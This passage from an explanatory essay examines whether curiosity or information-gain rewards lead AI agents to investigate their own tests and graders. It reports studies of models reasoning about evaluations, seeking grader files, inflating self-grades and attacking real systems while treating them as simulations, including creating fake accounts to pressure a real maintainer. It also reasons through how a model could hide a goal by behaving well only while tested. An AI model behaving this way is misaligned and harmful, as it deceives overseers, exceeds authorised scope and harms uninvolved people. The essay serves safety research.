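These agents maximise reward, but the same change would matter for a knowledge-seeking agent. If its uncertainty covers the whole universe, it also wants to learn about its own program. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a program that presses red buttons or one that presses blue buttons. Seeing which colour it presses would give it 1 bit of information.

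An agent that is unsure of its own choices has an easy source of information, since it could do pointless things just to see what it does. It might even find the delusion box more interesting, because the argument against using the box assumes that the agent knows what program it will give the box. An agent that doesn't know this could learn about itself from the result.

### Would a curious AI be safe?

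Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence, because it would keep studying the real world as its designers intended, whereas the other three designs would satisfy themselves with false observations. An agent can study the real world as intended and still harm people.

Elon Musk made a stronger claim when he launched xAI in 2023, proposing that making an AI "maximally curious" was probably the safest approach. His reason, quoted in Fortune (2023), was that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than a world without it, and more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids combined. He still held this view in an October 2026 interview. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he doubts that people can stay in control of a far more intelligent AI, and hopes that a curious one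 would value human civilisation as something to study.

This argument has some merit. The reasoning that keeps a knowledge-seeking agent away from the ledge would also make it reluctant to destroy anything it still expected to learn from, such as a library it hadn't read. It would have more reason to preserve people than rocks, because people are harder to predict and so leave it more to learn.

Scott Alexander replied to Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulations. Once it had learned what it could from human happiness, it might move on, as researchers who built colonies of contented rats later returned to less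 pleasant experiments.

The definition of information gain supports this objection because it doesn't refer to anyone's welfare. Suppose a robot wants to know whether someone is allergic to peanuts and considers either answer equally likely. Asking would give the right answer 90% of the time, for an information gain of 0.531 bits. Secretly feeding the person peanuts would reveal the answer with certainty, for a gain of 1 bit. A robot that wants only information about the allergy would choose the peanuts. It would count the person's death only as the loss of whatever else it could have learned from them, and a sufficiently detailed scan could remove even that reason to keep them alive.

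Some of Alexander's other examples depend on how the designer measures curiosity. He suggests an AI might replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex. An entropy-seeker might do this, but an information-seeker that understands the noise would not. He also imagines an AI that empties the solar system to be certain of every fact about it. An agent rewarded for certainty about the present state of the world might do that, just as it might jump into a trap. Orseau's knowledge-seeker would gain nothing from an empty solar system, because nothing would be left to study. Changing the reward in these ways would not protect the person with the allergy.

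A company also has to give the AI the intended kind of curiosity. Alexander argues that an AI could pass every test of curiosity during training and still have acquired a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did with keys and coins. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same objection to xAI's plan for a "truth-seeking" AI. It cites a 2025 incident in which xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows how badly an instruction can misfire, but it did not test an agent trained to gain information. The page adds that a superintelligence that did care about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy,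 healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it began to hurt people. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop. Ring and Orseau's argument about changeable code implies that such an AI would also try to prevent any correction that it expected to leave it knowing less.

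## The argument that such a reward leads an agent to investigate its own situation

A knowledge-seeker that wants to keep learning has a reason to protect its code, and so to find out who could change it. The agents that people actually train may have no such reason, because their designers choose which discoveries earn a reward. The argument that they would investigate their own situation anyway needs five premises:

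1. The unknowns that earn reward include facts about the agent's own situation.
2. The agent is uncertain about those facts and can act to resolve them.
3. Resolving them pays better than other inquiries.
4. Training reinforces this kind of inquiry often enough to form a disposition.
5. The disposition persists where the agent earns no bonus.

An agent that calculates its expected information gain before every move needs only the first three, because it will act on the calculation the first time an opportunity comes up. A trained policy also needs the fourth, because it changes only in response to rewards it has already received. The fifth matters when training ends and the bonus stops.

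### Which facts earn a reward

Some designers list the unknowns one by one. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes HORIZON, an agent for a game of several matches. Its bonus has two parts:

$$r_t^{i} = \beta_1(k)\,\Delta H_{\text{parameters}} + \beta_2(k)\,\Delta H_{\text{relics}}$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the fall in entropy at one step, for the game's hidden parameters in the first term and for the locations of relics in the second. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ depend on the match number $k$. The first premise is false for HORIZON, because discovering that its developers were recording the match would change neither term unless the recording was a clue to the parameters or the relics.

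Other rewards cover more unknowns. In *MaxInfoRL* (2024), these include both how the world responds to the agent's actions and the reward function, and every observation includes the reward that the agent has just received. An agent trained this way earns a bonus for learning how its designers score it, but it learns this only as a rule that connects situations and actions to numbers. If a robot's score dropped whenever a supervisor stood nearby, and its sensors showed the supervisor, the robot could earn the bonus by learning that pattern, but not by learning who wrote the rule.

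An agent can also have a model of itself that leaves out its training and oversight. *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018) trained a curious agent to play with objects in a realistic three-dimensional world, and gave it a "self-model" alongside its model of the world. The self-model represented the agent's internal state and did not cover tests or graders.

### Rewards tied to a known answer

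Answer-conditioned information gain, the most common version for language models, usually doesn't satisfy the first premise, because it depends only on the probability the agent assigns to an answer the designer chose. If the answer in a game of Twenty Questions is "violin", an agent gets no reward for learning that the game is a test, because this doesn't change the probability it assigns to "violin".

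There are two exceptions. The designated answer could be about the agent itself, for example, if developers trained a model to work out whether it was in a test and rewarded each step towards the correct reply. A fact about the test could also be a clue to an ordinary answer. Suppose a model gives "violin" a probability of 0.1%, then recognises the game as a benchmark with 50 possible words and raises the probability to 2%. The model earns 4.3 bits for this discovery, more than it would for most questions.

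Without either exception, training could still teach the agent a general skill. The models that Auzina and colleagues trained on Twenty Questions also became better at other questioning tasks. But the prompt in each training game defined what the model was searching for, so the models practised inquiry without having to choose what to inquire about.

A skill can still affect what an agent does, even without changing its reason to ask questions, because a skilled agent needs fewer of them to find the answer. Suppose there are 16 equally likely ways in which someone might review an agent's work, and knowing the right one would raise the agent's score by 3 points. Each yes-or-no question lowers the score by half a point. An agent that halves the possibilities each time needs four questions and loses 2 points, so asking is worthwhile. An agent that can only name the possibilities one at a time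 needs 8.4 questions on average and loses 4.2 points, so it doesn't start.

### What an agent can find out

The second premise holds only if the agent is unsure of a fact and has some way to learn it. Carlsmith's example is a robot butler. It has to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over plants, the time so that it can schedule appointments, and its own abilities so that it can judge which tasks it can manage. Similarly, an assistant that can read email and browse the live internet on a user's computer can also read about the company that trains it.

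A sealed environment, such as Twenty Questions, gives the agent no such access. Carlsmith also suspects that some valuable work, including coding and parts of alignment research, may not require situational awareness, and recommends exploring how far developers can avoid it.

A model can also be told something without knowing that it applies to itself. In a footnote, Carlsmith writes a sentence telling whatever model is predicting it that the model is a language model in training at OpenAI, on a particular server. The details are invented, and Carlsmith finds it unclear what a model should conclude from them. Many models from different companies may train on the same sentence, so a model would need evidence from its own surroundings to tell which one it is.

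Developers could try to remove the uncertainty by telling the agent its situation at the start. This works only if the agent believes them. If it thinks such statements are false one time in ten, checking whether it is in a test is still worth 0.469 bits.

### One bit among many

The question "Is this a test or real use?" has two answers, so settling it yields at most 1 bit, and less if the agent already leans one way. An unread manual for a machine with 40 switches, each equally likely to do any of four things, holds 80 bits. If the manual takes ten steps to read, it yields 8 bits a step, so the agent will read it first even if it could settle the question in one step.

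The source of the bits doesn't have to be useful, either. If a reward covers the current state of the world, a fair die can hold an agent's attention just as the random screen did. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that each throw is worth $\ln 6$ nats, or about 2.6 bits. That is more than the agent would earn by finding out whether it was in a test.

A LessWrong post called *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes that people care far more about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about the number of valence electrons in carbon, and argues that no simple formalism captures such preferences. A person who suspected that colleagues were secretly testing them would probably find the question gripping, but an agent rewarded for each bit of information it gains has no reason to rank that question above any other with two equally likely answers.

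The limit of 1 bit applies only to that question. An agent's whole situation may hold much more information. For example, a grading program with 20 independent on-off settings holds up to 20 bits. If the program is easy to open, it may be a better source than the manual. An agent with unlimited time might also reach the question about the test after reading everything else. The reward therefore doesn't steer the agent away from its own situation, but it doesn't give facts about that situation priority either.

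Cohen and colleagues' theorem provides a theoretical exception. It implies that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually either reads its grader's code or loses the ability to, however little it expects to learn. But an agent that maximises expected information gain is not necessarily asymptotically optimal.

### Learning when the episode will end

A fact that gives an agent little or no reward by itself can help it get much more reward elsewhere. Suppose an agent will run for either 10 steps or 100, with equal probability, and it can enter one of two rooms but cannot switch later. Room A gives 1 bit per step for the first 10 steps and nothing afterwards. Room B gives nothing for the first 10 steps and 1 bit per step afterwards. The agent can also spend one step reading a schedule that shows how long it will run, but it gets no reward for reading it.

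| Choice | Bits if it runs for 10 steps | Bits if it runs for 100 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter room A at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enter room B at once | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Read the schedule, then choose | 9 | 89 | 49 |

By reading the schedule, the agent gains an average of 4 bits more than it would from its best choice without reading it. The time at which its operators will stop it is a fact about its own situation, and the agent has a reason to look it up even though the designer did not include it among the rewarded unknowns. This case is the strongest support for the third premise, and it does not depend on the first.

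The agent should read the schedule only if it gives the long run a probability between 1.25% and 90%. If it is 95% sure of a long run, going straight to room B yields an expected 85.5 bits and reading the schedule first yields 85, so the agent skips the schedule.

Whether the agent reads the schedule first also depends on how it plans. An agent that looks one step ahead enters room A, the only move that gives a bit immediately. An agent that discounts each further step by 10% also enters room A. It would choose that room even if the schedule showed a long run, so reading first would only delay its bits. Reading first is worth 5.7 bits to this agent, compared with 6.5 for entering room A at once. With a discount of 5%, reading first is worth more, at 9.1 bits compared with 8.0.

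An open-loop planner, the kind Wei compares with the optimal one, doesn't consider choosing a room based on what the schedule shows, so it values "read, then enter B" at 44.5 bits and goes straight into B for 45. If the designer includes the running time among the rewarded unknowns, reading earns one more bit and the total rises to 45.5. This planner therefore reads the schedule only if the reward covers the agent's own situation.

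Most facts about an agent's situation will not have this kind of value. If the books in a library are blank during tests but not otherwise, an agent deciding between the library and the garden should find out whether it is in a test. If the books are the same either way, knowing whether it is in a test can't improve the decision.

The example also works with coins in the rooms instead of bits. An agent that earned a point for each coin would gain 4 points on average by reading the schedule. Any agent that plans ahead and collects its reward over time can therefore have an instrumental reason to investigate its situation, whether or not it is rewarded for information. But the ordinary work of an agent rewarded for information is choosing where to look, so facts about time limits and access may be useful to it more often.

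### Experiments on the source of reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that agents that maximise reward have an instrumental reason to investigate their own situation. When a designer sends a large reward to show that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what the reward was for. It may conclude that the reward was for the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

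The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article about the paper, explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its past rewards fit two hypotheses, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. A rational and sufficiently advanced agent should test them if it can do so without risking much reward, for example by placing a piece of paper with another number between the box and the camera. It would find that the reward matches the number on the paper, and would then try to control what the camera sees.

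Suppose the box shows 0.5, the agent has 100 steps left, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that reward follows the camera. If it does, holding up a paper with a 1 on it would add half a point per step, so finding out is worth about 5 points. With one step left, it would be worth 0.05. One remedy the paper discusses is *myopia*, which means making an agent care only about the near future, though its authors have concerns about all the remedies they discuss.

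This supports the claim that facts about grading can be unusually valuable to agents that plan to obtain reward. But a trained policy need not aim for reward, as Turner argued. And a planner that calculates its own information gain receives no number from outside, so it would learn only how a camera works from the experiment with the paper.

### An empty corridor and a familiar log

A novelty bonus gives an agent a different incentive to learn facts about itself than an information-gain reward does. Suppose a household robot has opened a certain log 99 times to check its battery. The log also shows whether the current session is a test, but the robot has never recorded that entry and considers both answers equally likely. The robot has also never entered the empty corridor next to the charging station, although it can predict exactly what is there.

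| Option | Novelty bonus | Expected information gain about the session (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | 1 | 0 |
| Open the log for the 100th time | 0.1 | 1 |

The robot with a novelty bonus enters the corridor, while the one rewarded for information about the session rereads the log. The first robot can still come across facts about the session, since it would open an unread file called "grading" for the same reason as any other unread file. But among 10,000 files, it would open about 5,000 on average before reaching that one, whereas the second robot could start by reading the file names.

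Some uncertainty also returns after an agent has run out of new things to explore. *What Does The User Want?* (2021) trained a dialogue agent with a reward for information about the user's needs. It contrasts this with curiosity about how the environment works, which fades as the agent learns. Even when the agent has explored everything, each new user wants something different, so it has to ask again. Some facts about an agent's own situation also change from one session to the next. The robot may know every corner of the house and still not know whether today's session is a test or how long it will last.

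### Does training provide enough practice?

Premise 4 requires training to reward this kind of inquiry often, which is hard to reconcile with the second premise. During training, the answer to "Am I in training?" is always yes. An agent that learns from experience will become nearly certain of this, so checking will earn almost nothing. If it starts with no opinion about how common training episodes are and the first 1,000 are all training, it gives the next one a probability of about 0.1% of being anything else. Checking then earns an expected 0.011 bits. The same applies to the name of the company and to any grader that never changes, because the agent can learn such facts once and keep them in its weights.

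The reward is more likely to lead an agent to investigate facts that change from one episode to the next, such as the time limit, which of several graders will score the work, whether anyone reads the logs, and what the current user wants. If developers vary these facts during training and leave evidence about them that the agent can find, the agent can be rewarded for learning them anew in each episode. Developers might vary them for ordinary reasons, such as making a model robust to different instructions or time limits.

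Even then, the agent might rarely practice investigating its situation. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a file about the grading, and an untrained agent opens it in 1% of those episodes. In a million episodes, it would open the file ten times. Each time, it might earn 1 bit on top of 20 bits from its ordinary work, and chance differences in that work could easily obscure the extra bit. It would be hard for training to strengthen such a specific habit. A broader habit, such as reading any unfamiliar file, would be easier to strengthen because it would earn rewards in most episodes, and it would also lead the agent to read the file about the grading.

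The case for the fourth premise therefore depends on generalisation. A policy that has learned to resolve whatever it is unsure about would not need specific practice with graders. Mallen and Shlegeris's argument that varied training favours general motivations supports this. Carlsmith's point about small losses of reward counts against it, because an agent that reads every file has less time for the ones that matter.

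### After the bonus stops

Some designers reduce the reward for inquiry during training. HORIZON's weights fall linearly from the first match to the last, so that the agent reduces its uncertainty early and uses what it has learned later. If a weight started at 1 and ended at 0.2 over five matches, the same discovery would earn 1 in the first match, 0.6 in the third and 0.2 in the fifth. This trains the agent to investigate less in later matches. A constant bonus does not, so the disposition to investigate may be more likely to persist after the bonus ends, just as the agents in Langosco and colleagues' mazes kept seeking keys they no longer needed.

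An agent may also keep inquiring because inquiry remains useful. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes this point about learning in general. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the If Anyone Builds It website shows when such inquiry would end, using the example of a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake but doesn't know the best recipe. It might use up a whole galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind, until further improvements became negligible. It would then stop experimenting all at once and make the best kind forever.

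The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether an agent will investigate its own situation. An agent that reads the schedule only to choose a room has no further use for it once it knows how long it will run, so it won't ask who wrote the schedule or why. An agent with a drive to resolve uncertainty might go on to ask those questions, even with both rooms locked. The instrumental agent is harder to predict from its training, though, because a new task can make any fact useful. If a later task let it earn more when no one was checking, it would have a reason to learn who was checking, even if it had never shown interest in that before.

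So the behaviour can occur even if the fifth premise is false. Experiments are needed to find out what language models do when they can obtain facts about their tests and graders.

### Knowledge and motive

An agent may know everything about its tests and still have no wish to deceive anyone. Carlsmith gives three requirements for scheming: situational awareness, a goal that extends beyond the episode, and a belief that scoring well now will serve that goal. Investigating its own situation gives an agent only the first. If a robot knows it is being tested but its only goal is a tidy room by noon, it has nothing to gain later from behaving differently while the testers watch.

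*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) illustrates the difference. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined their reward, the models gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, although some overconfidence remained. The paper warns that this remedy may not be enough for situationally aware models, which could inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether developers deploy them. The reward alone was enough to inflate grades in the experiment, but a model that inflates them to influence deployment must know what the grades are for and have a reason to care about being deployed.

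The reward for information might also supply the motive. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might acquire the goal of collecting as many as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. Training does not directly push it towards the longer-term goal, but a model with either goal may score equally well. Similarly, a model trained to learn as much as it can in each conversation might come to want to learn as much as it can with no time limit.

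That goal could favour deception. Suppose such a model discovers that it is being tested and that developers will withdraw any model that opens private files. Opening one now would give it 20 bits of information, but it expects to learn 1,000 bits if it is released. It will leave the file alone if it thinks that doing so raises its chance of release by more than 2 percentage points, and the developers will see a model that respects privacy. A model that cared only about the current conversation would open the file, and the test would catch it. The wish to know can itself be the dangerous goal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of an AI that puts truth above all else.

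The training algorithm affects how likely the longer goal is. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day counted as an episode. Agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, learned to take the point. Some agents trained with Q-learning learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore later episodes. Developers who reward information gain one conversation at a time therefore can't assume that every algorithm will limit an agent's interest to that conversation.

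Even if an information reward supplied no motive, it could matter when a model learns about its training. Carlsmith argues that before a model understands its training, training penalises a schemer's goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward within the episode. A model that wants information above all will open the private file, and developers can correct it. Once the model understands that it is in training, it can hide the goal by behaving well, and the correction stops. A reward that led a model to this understanding earlier would give developers less time to find and change a bad goal.

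In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would account for much of the good behaviour of a somewhat better-than-human model after ordinary training. He assumed that the model has goals and is situationally aware, so most of the remaining doubt is about its motives. A reward that makes models better at discovering their situation would make that awareness more likely, but would not resolve the doubt about motives unless it also changed them.

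## What language models do to learn about their tests and graders

A language model can reason about whether someone is testing it without looking for evidence, and it may not update its conclusion when it comes across good evidence. Reasoning, looking and updating therefore need separate measurements. Only looking counts as situational information gathering, though it helps little if the model misinterprets what it finds. Most of the evidence on these behaviors comes from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

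### Reasoning about tests

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* that researchers can read before they act. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the chains of thought of the model o3 at different points in its training. They studied reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training.

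o3 stated that it was in an alignment test in 2% of samples from such tests at the start of this stretch and in 20.6% by the end, although the training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so o3 had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured *metagaming*, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code. This counts even if the model is wrong about what earns reward or doesn't work out whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use. During training, metagaming increased on both the alignment and engineering tests.

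Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a grader, but doesn't explain the rise. In one scenario that pressured o3 to falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming climbed steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

The incentives in the scenario affected how much o3 reasoned about the evaluation. In both versions of one test, o3 was told openly that it was in an evaluation, and only the consequences of its score differed. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training when a score above a certain threshold would block deployment, but not when a score below it would. This is consistent with a model that thinks about its situation when the answer bears on a choice. A model that wanted to understand its situation for its own sake should have shown some increase in both versions. This is only one scenario, though, and Schoen and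 Nitishinskaya warn that it may be hard to tell whether metagaming is terminal or instrumental.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table gives the share of samples with metagaming in three scenarios, before that training and in the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Scenario | Late in capabilities training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A test where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
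| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log scenario, the share of samples with misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish these two possibilities.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. The researchers checked flagged cases by hand and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In the confirmed cases, the model never recognised that it was in deployment.

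Written reasoning probably understates how often models take their graders into account. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

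### Looking for the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also counted how often o3 looked for information about its tests or graders. They compared two *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved early and late in the same capabilities training, and included only samples in which the model could run commands on a computer.

One group of five evaluations tested whether a model pursues reward directly. Some left a grading program in the model's working folder, and others gave the model documents in which the user, the developer and the grader wanted different things. Each checkpoint searched for or opened grading material in roughly a quarter to a third of 507 samples, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Both checkpoints also searched for it in a second group of 13 evaluations designed to detect scheming, with more than 16,000 samples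 per checkpoint.

This is situational information gathering, but the count is broad enough to include cases where the model came across a grading script while exploring its task folder and then opened it. A programmer new to a project would also open the test files to learn what the code should do. Højmark and colleagues point out that a search does not by itself show an intent to cheat. The late checkpoint may also explore its folders more thoroughly in general, and so open more files of every kind.

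Two other signs of interest in the grader did not clearly rise. On these reward-pursuit evaluations, the checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues suspect that metagaming distorts such measures, because a model that recognises a test of whether it follows graders may choose against the grader if it thinks the testers want that. The researchers consider the overall comparison between the two checkpoints inconclusive, so the rise in searches is weak evidence on its own.

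METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had used its intermediate submissions on a task to learn about the hidden tests that would score it. This was more deliberate than the previous case, and clearly different from a programmer's ordinary look around a project.

### What a belief about the grader is worth

Information about a grader has value to a model only if it would change what the model does. Højmark and colleagues measured this by changing what o3 believed:

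1. They generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish without it.
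4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

The documents describe the grader and the leadership as having conflicting preferences because a model that saw only the grader's preference might have followed it believing that its developers wanted the same thing.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
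|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training, each based on about 300 samples. The differences are more informative than the individual rates, because documents about honesty seem to make a model more honest whichever preference they attribute to the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

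Finding out what the grader rewards would therefore seldom change the early checkpoint's choice, but it would usually change the late one's. A model like the late checkpoint has an instrumental reason to learn about its grader, even if it doesn't value information for its own sake. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would act on that reason, because training gave it the belief directly and left it nothing to investigate.

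Rewards that a model can earn by cheating seem to make it depend more on what it thinks the grader prefers. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its tests. On questions of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's answers by 33 percentage points and the retrained model's by 86.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

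Models that obtain evidence about their situation may not believe it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. Each prompt described a fictional target and said the model had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left internet access open, so each model started with a false belief about its surroundings and then found much evidence against it.

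In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers checked how the model had interpreted the results of its actions. In its chain of thought, the model treated them as part of a simulation 72% of the time, did not address whether they were real 27% of the time, and clearly recognised a sign of the real internet 1% of the time. The researchers then showed the same results, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. The model was therefore able to recognise this evidence, even though it rarely did so after many hours on the task.

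Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. In five places, when it saw signs of a real system, it noted that its next step would work either way.

A second model, built for internal research and about as capable, did investigate. Its target machine had shut down partway through the exercise, and while looking for it the model reached the internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about and testing whether this internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system and 38% as pointing to a simulation, while a fresh copy read 66% as pointing to a real system. When the researchers replayed the inquiry, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

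This is the clearest example in the incidents of a model gathering information about its own situation, and the behavior looks instrumental. The model began its inquiry only when it had lost its target. Anthropic also replayed the episode from the moment the model discovered the loss, and told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time. A model that valued knowledge of its situation for its own sake might have kept investigating. When the researchers replayed the inquiry with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model attacked none of the real targets, but it always started looking for others that might be simulated.

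A reward for information gain could have strengthened this mistake. Suppose the model began its inquiry undecided and ended it 95% sure that it was in a simulation. A reward for the fall in entropy would give that false conclusion 0.71 bits. Answer-conditioned information gain, with "real" as the correct answer, would give it −3.32 bits. But the people who ran the exercise also believed it was closed to the internet. If they had supplied "simulated" as the correct answer, the same conclusion would have received 0.93 bits.

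In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 did not ask whether it had permission. It recognised that it had reached a real company, whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not have that permission.

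### Evidence that changes what a model states but not what it does

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

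Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation to see how much evidence would stop the attack. Long tasks overflow a model's memory, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers paused Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and edited its summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Starting from each edited summary, they had the model continue the task in some runs and answer questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise in others.

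After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do real harm.

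Anthropic had found a similar gap between what the model recognized and what it did in its own incident. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when there were stronger signs of a real system. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned the plan only when its results included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

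If a model will go ahead whatever it learns, it gains nothing by checking, which may be why Mythos 5 didn't check. It may also have avoided checking because a clear answer could have kept it from finishing the task, since it did stop when the answer was unmistakable. Unlike an ideal planner, which never does worse by learning something, a trained model that would stop if it became certain can do better at its task by staying uncertain.

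Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one favoured the answer "simulated". For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Humans who use such tools keep the same kind of file, so it was not evidence either way. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the bias helps the models complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

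This evidence counts against the idea that capable models have a general drive to learn the truth about their situation. Mythos 5 had many hours and easy tests it could have run, but it did not investigate. However, the evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, and Mythos 5 did worse than other models on most of these measures. Models could also have a weak drive that is outweighed by their motivation to finish the task.

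Asking a model questions is also an imperfect way to find out what it believes. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question assured it that the operators would not read the reply. Its reports about its situation therefore depended partly on who it thought would read them.

Models differ widely in how readily they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the others in less than 10%. Every model except Astra said more often that internet services were real than that they were simulated, so models can also mistake a simulation for reality, the opposite of the mistake Mythos 5 made in the incidents.

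In these challenges, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models have better values or are better at noticing when someone is checking.

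### Isolating the effect of the reward

None of these studies reports an information-gain reward in the training it examined. Metagaming and searches for graders both increased in o3 during training that OpenAI describes only as reinforcement learning for capabilities. Outcome rewards, combined with what a model has already learned from its training text, may therefore be enough to produce both behaviours. Developers can't assume that leaving out an information-gain reward will prevent them.

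The studies do not measure whether a reward for information gain would increase models' efforts to learn about their tests and graders. Auzina and colleagues did give models this reward when training them on Twenty Questions, but those models had no grader files to look for.

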